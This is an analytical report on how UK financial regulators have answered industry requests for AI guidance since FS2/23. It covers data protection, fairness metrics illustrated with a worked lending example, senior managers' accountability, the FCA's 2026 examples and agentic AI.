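Two respondents thought data regulation was already sufficient, but FS2/23 doesn't give their reasons. They could fairly argue that general duties apply to all of a firm's data, and that some rules are deliberately narrow because a mistake in trade reports and a leak of medical records are different problems.

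### Erasing data and automating decisions

Other complaints concerned data protection law. One response pointed to guidance that the right to erasure under UK GDPR, which lets people require an organisation to delete their data in some cases, extends to personal data used to train AI. A bank can delete a customer's record from a database, but training spreads the record's influence across many of the model's parameters, and developers have only a limited ability to remove it. The surest method is to retrain the model without the record, which is expensive. A bank that bought its model can't do this without the supplier.

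When the regulators asked about barriers to AI, many respondents saw none. Those who disagreed mostly named data protection and privacy. One found it hard to work out how UK GDPR applies to AI. Another thought UK GDPR amounted to a ban on automated decision-making, which overstated the law even at the time. It restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but allowed them if the person gave explicit consent, a contract made them necessary, or other law authorised them.

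Parliament has since loosened the restriction. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The change meets much of the respondents' objection, but it makes it more of a problem when a supplier doesn't explain its model, because a bank will struggle to deal with an applicant's challenge if it cannot find out how the model reached its score. The Act leaves the right to erasure in place, so the difficulty with erasure remains.

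### One model, several regulators

If a bank's model turned down too many applicants from one ethnic group, several authorities could get involved. The FCA could ask whether the bank had met the Consumer Duty, and the PRA could ask whether the bank was managing its model risk. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010. The regulators acknowledged in DP5/22 that a discriminatory decision by an AI system could breach both the Equality Act and the FCA's rules.

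Such overlap is manageable if the authorities agree on what they want. Respondents asked them to align their principles, metrics and interpretation of key concepts, and some wanted them to reduce overlaps and clarify how each sector's rules fit in. Overlapping rules can make it difficult to test for bias, for example. The Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor whether particular groups get poor outcomes, and some respondents suggested collecting more data to do this. But ethnicity is sensitive data under data protection law, so a bank may hesitate to collect it. When DP5/22 came out, a data protection bill before Parliament included a provision on using such data to monitor AI for bias, but the bill never became law.

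Respondents wanted international coordination mostly for commercial reasons. Conflicting requirements raise compliance costs for firms that operate in several countries or want to enter new markets, and respondents did not want UK rules to put UK firms at a disadvantage. A few were concerned about data localisation, the requirement to keep data within a territory, which they expected a proposed EU certification scheme for cloud services to impose. One respondent wanted authorities to share information and lessons across borders.

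These requests are hard to reconcile with most respondents' preference for technology-neutral rules in the UK, because the UK could not copy the EU's AI Act and also avoid AI-specific rules. Some respondents said broad principles would work alongside foreign rules better than detailed rules that might conflict with them. Broad principles would reduce direct conflicts, but a bank operating in both the UK and the EU would still have to comply with the EU's Act.

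Regulators have coordinated most on suppliers. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee critical third parties. They have also signed a memorandum of understanding on coordination and information sharing, because other jurisdictions may regulate the same companies, according to the FCA. Bloomberg's European director also supported coordination, responding to the company's designation as a critical third party by saying that "a coherent global approach will be key", Wraight reported.

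Progress on data and fairness is harder to see. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum joins the FCA with the UK's competition, communications and data protection regulators. It already existed when respondents wrote, but neither the PRA nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission was a member. In July 2026 the Mills Review still recommended that the FCA deepen coordination at home and abroad on data, resilience and consumer protection, according to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026).

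## What practical guidance did respondents ask for, and what have they received?

Respondents wanted to see how the existing rules apply to AI in practice. For almost three years after FS2/23, the regulators mostly told firms which rules applied, until the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. The examples partly meet the requests on fairness and governance, but they are less helpful on the hardest request, which was to know what a senior manager must do to avoid personal blame when an AI system goes wrong.

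### What respondents asked for

The Bank of England reports in FS2/23 that several respondents asked what bias and fairness mean for AI models under the Equality Act 2010 and the Consumer Duty. Others asked for more clarity on explainability, or on who in a firm is responsible for a model's results. Some called for a single overview of the law that already applies to AI.

Some respondents wanted case studies to show "what good looks like", and the "live" guidance in the ten key points would include examples of best practice. Live guidance can keep up with technology better than a rule, which regulators can usually change only after consulting. But it is harder to rely on, because a bank that approved a model in March needs to know which version applied then, particularly if a supervisor asks about the decision two years later.

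One respondent pointed to Singapore, whose financial regulator had published case studies of organisations applying its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The studies described the obstacles those organisations first faced. The regulator had also released an open-source software toolkit, which the respondent thought could especially help smaller firms.

A minority did not want more guidance, at least on senior managers' duties, and three respondents warned that it could duplicate or confuse what already existed. Their concern is reasonable because a lender checking a model for bias already answers to several authorities, and another document that used "fairness" in a slightly different sense would make the job harder. The stocktake that other respondents wanted would help by showing where existing documents overlap.

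### Two kinds of fairness

Fairness needed guidance more than most subjects because a lender can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The lender has enough money for 130 loans and, unrealistically, knows in advance who will repay. It could approve the 130 who would repay, or it could approve 65 from each group, starting with those who would repay.

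| | Approve everyone who would repay | Approve 65 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A: 80%, B: 50% | A: 65%, B: 65% |
| Good payers refused | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 15, B: 0 |
| Defaulters approved | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 15 |

Respondents listed six fairness metrics of two kinds. Demographic parity, statistical parity difference and disparate impact compare approval rates between groups. Equalised odds, average odds difference and equalised opportunity difference compare errors between groups, for example whether someone who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group.

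The first policy makes no errors in either group but leaves a gap of 30 percentage points in approval rates. The second closes that gap but creates gaps among good payers and among defaulters. A good payer has an 81% chance of approval in group A (65 out of 80) and a 100% chance in group B. A defaulter has no chance of approval in group A and a 30% chance in group B (15 out of 50).

A cleverer model would not get round this. If good payers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do defaulters, the gap in approval rates is:

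(0.8 − 0.5) × (good payers' chance of approval − defaulters' chance of approval)

The gap disappears only if the lender approves defaulters as readily as good payers, in which case it has no use for the model.

The Equality Act doesn't specify a metric. Approval rates of 80% and 50% could amount to indirect discrimination, unless the lender shows that its criteria are a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding loans that people can't repay is plausibly a legitimate aim. Setting a tougher cut-off for group A because of its members' ethnicity would probably be direct discrimination against the 15 good payers it refused, and a lender cannot justify direct race discrimination. The 15 defaulters in group B would have debts they couldn't repay, which would not be a good outcome under the Consumer Duty.

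So existing law seems to favour the first policy, provided the lender can justify the gap. Real lenders also have to predict who will repay, and their records may make group B look riskier than it is. Useful guidance would specify what evidence is enough to show a genuine difference. One respondent argued that regulators should work with industry to decide which metrics suit each context, and this seems right. A few thought it was too early to choose metrics.

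Other uses of AI may call for metrics unrelated to fairness. Respondents suggested judging a model that detects money laundering by its precision (the share of flagged records that are actually suspicious) and recall (the share of suspicious records that it flags).

Several respondents also wanted firms to use "explainability metrics", such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a model's score among the inputs that produced it, so it might attribute most of a refusal to two missed payments. LIME builds a simpler model that approximates the original for cases similar to the one being explained. Both methods produce explanations, but neither measures whether the customer or the senior manager could understand them. Guidance would need to cover how much explanation each of them needs.

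### What are "reasonable steps"?

Question 14 was about how to interpret "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR when a firm uses AI. The regulator must show that the responsible manager did less to prevent or stop the firm's breach than someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do.

FCA guidance from 2017 lists what the regulator considers, including what the manager knew or ought to have known. If the manager delegated the work, the FCA asks whether the delegate was competent and whether the manager kept overseeing them.

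The conduct rules for senior managers also require reasonable steps, and the PRA has enforced this requirement in a case involving technology. In April 2023 it fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its outsourcing for a botched IT migration in 2018. The case is relevant to managers who rely on a supplier's AI, although it concerned conventional systems.

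The guidance is harder to apply to a system that changes or acts without a person's approval. A manager can ask a deputy to explain a decision and use the answer to judge whether to keep trusting the deputy, but an opaque model provides no such explanation. Suppose a mortgage model that keeps learning after launch starts refusing more self-employed applicants. The head of mortgages gets a monthly report in which total approvals look normal, and nobody spots the pattern for six months. The 2017 guidance leaves plenty of room for legal dispute afterwards over whether that report was enough, and gives the manager little help in deciding beforehand whether it should break down refusals by type of applicant.

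In DP5/22 the regulators raised the idea of defining reasonable steps for each stage of an AI system's life. For the mortgage model, these might include testing refusals by type of applicant before launch and, once the model was running, setting a level of refusals that triggers a human review.

Most respondents wanted further guidance, but only if it was practical or actionable. Three stressed that the regulators should work with industry on its content. Asking for practical guidance is sensible, because telling managers to "ensure appropriate oversight" would add nothing to the existing test. But the more exact the list of steps, the easier it is for a manager to complete it, ignore an obvious warning sign and still claim to have acted reasonably. The regulators could reduce this risk by presenting the steps as examples and keeping the general test.

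### From restating the rules to promising examples

The regulators' first substantial statements after FS2/23 came in April 2024. The FCA's AI update listed the existing rules that supported each of the government's AI principles, such as fairness and accountability. According to Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms*, the FCA's framework does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems, so the regulator referred firms to the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act in good faith. Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update* noted that consumers harmed by AI could use existing routes such as the Financial Ombudsman Service. In their letter that month, Woods and Breeden also relied on the existing framework for the Bank and the PRA.

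These statements helped firms find the relevant rules, but they were of little help to a firm that already knew the Consumer Duty applied and wanted to know how to test a model against it.

The FCA moved faster to help firms experiment. Two respondents had stressed the value of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The FCA opened an AI Lab in October 2024 and confirmed AI Live Testing in September 2025, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Such schemes mainly help the firms that take part, unless the regulator publishes what it learns.

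In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach. The law firm Ropes & Gray contrasted this criticism with the FCA's consistent refusal to write AI-specific rules. The Committee recommended that the FCA publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems they answer for. Respondents had made a similar point about senior managers under question 14 three years earlier.

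In June 2026, after the Committee reported, the FCA promised further guidance later that year, with examples on AI governance, model testing, customer fairness and explainability, according to Plenitude's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). It also opened an "AI Input Zone", where firms and others can describe how they use AI and the problems they meet. This at least resembles the continuing engagement respondents had asked for.

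The Mills Review followed in July with seven recommendations. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it called the UK's framework a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system" but warned that mismatches could emerge as AI became more autonomous. The Review also raised concerns about risks from AI systems that many firms share, which supervision of individual firms may miss.

### The October 2026 examples

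On 19 October the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on supervisory work, engagement with industry, and projects such as AI Live Testing, so firms outside those projects can now benefit from them. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Explainability, a topic promised in June, has no area of its own.

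The examples cover testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Testing by group would reveal the 80% and 50% approval rates in the lending example. But the examples introduce no new requirements, so the lender would still have to decide which metric to use and whether it could justify the difference.

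A firm therefore cannot break the law merely by departing from an example, but the examples may still affect how the FCA supervises it. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the good and poor practices, and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. A firm whose controls match an example of poor practice would have to justify them.

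TheCityUK, a trade body, reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others insisted that any clarification must not "harden into de facto prescriptive rules". Respondents to DP5/22 had split similarly over guidance for senior managers.

In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed the publication as a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". He added that insurers use AI in so many functions that their governance will have to distinguish between them. This suggests that a few examples will not give insurers all the guidance they need.

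The FCA added to the case studies in November by launching a platform of real-world examples of AI adoption. The FCA (2026) says the platform will help firms identify "emerging trends and opportunities", so firms may learn more from it about what their competitors are doing than about how to comply. The regulators' joint cyber practices, also from November, cover a subject that worried respondents in 2023. Respondents had warned that attackers could corrupt a model's training data, and that a firm might be unable to tell a compromised model from one that was performing badly. But FS2/23 records no specific request for guidance on cyberattacks.

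Guidance for regulated firms also does not cover most of the chatbots that people consult about money, because the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit. EconoTimes reported that in an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to recourse after advice from such a tool. The FCA has asked the providers for clear disclaimers but has set no deadline. After the Mills Review, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the boundary of its remit within three to six months.

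### The case against prescriptive rules

BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reported that the FCA's main argument against AI-specific rules is that the technology changes every three to six months. A detailed rule could be out of date before firms finish implementing it. Most respondents to DP5/22 would have agreed, since they opposed a definition of AI partly for the same reason.

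The speed of change is a convincing argument against rules that prescribe particular techniques. A requirement to use SHAP, for example, might soon look outdated. But it is a weaker argument against the guidance that respondents wanted. Questions such as whether a lender may accept unequal approval rates, or how closely a senior manager should watch a model, don't change every six months. Non-binding examples are also easy to revise, so the speed of change does little to explain why firms had to wait until October 2026 for such examples.

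### Who answers for an AI agent?

The accountability question has become harder since 2023 because firms are starting to use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the Mills Review describes a spectrum of five human roles. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, people set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee agents.

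Some respondents to DP5/22 saw a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the system does, as important protection against relying too heavily on AI. Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators' Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) reported that by April 2026 people in the industry were asking how this could apply meaningfully as AI took over more decisions. If an AI agent makes thousands of payments an hour, a senior manager can approve its limits but not each payment. Whether the manager had taken reasonable steps would then depend mostly on how well they set those limits and how quickly somebody would notice a breach.

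On 24 November 2026 the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), it reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents. But this does not answer what respondents had mostly wanted to know, which was which manager was accountable and how much that manager had to do.

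The October examples come closer because they cover how to assign responsibility within a firm. They still fall short of the stage-by-stage definition that the regulators suggested in DP5/22, and Rundle is right that they leave the FCA's expectations of senior managers unclear. The FCA met the Committee's deadline, but it has answered the request on consumer protection better than the one on senior managers. It also plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents that act on customers' behalf. The framework would cover accountability and delegated authority, but EconoTimes reported no deadline for it either.

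Enforcement may come before further guidance. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. A contested case against a senior manager could define reasonable steps for AI more precisely than anything the regulators have published, but too late to guide that manager's decisions.
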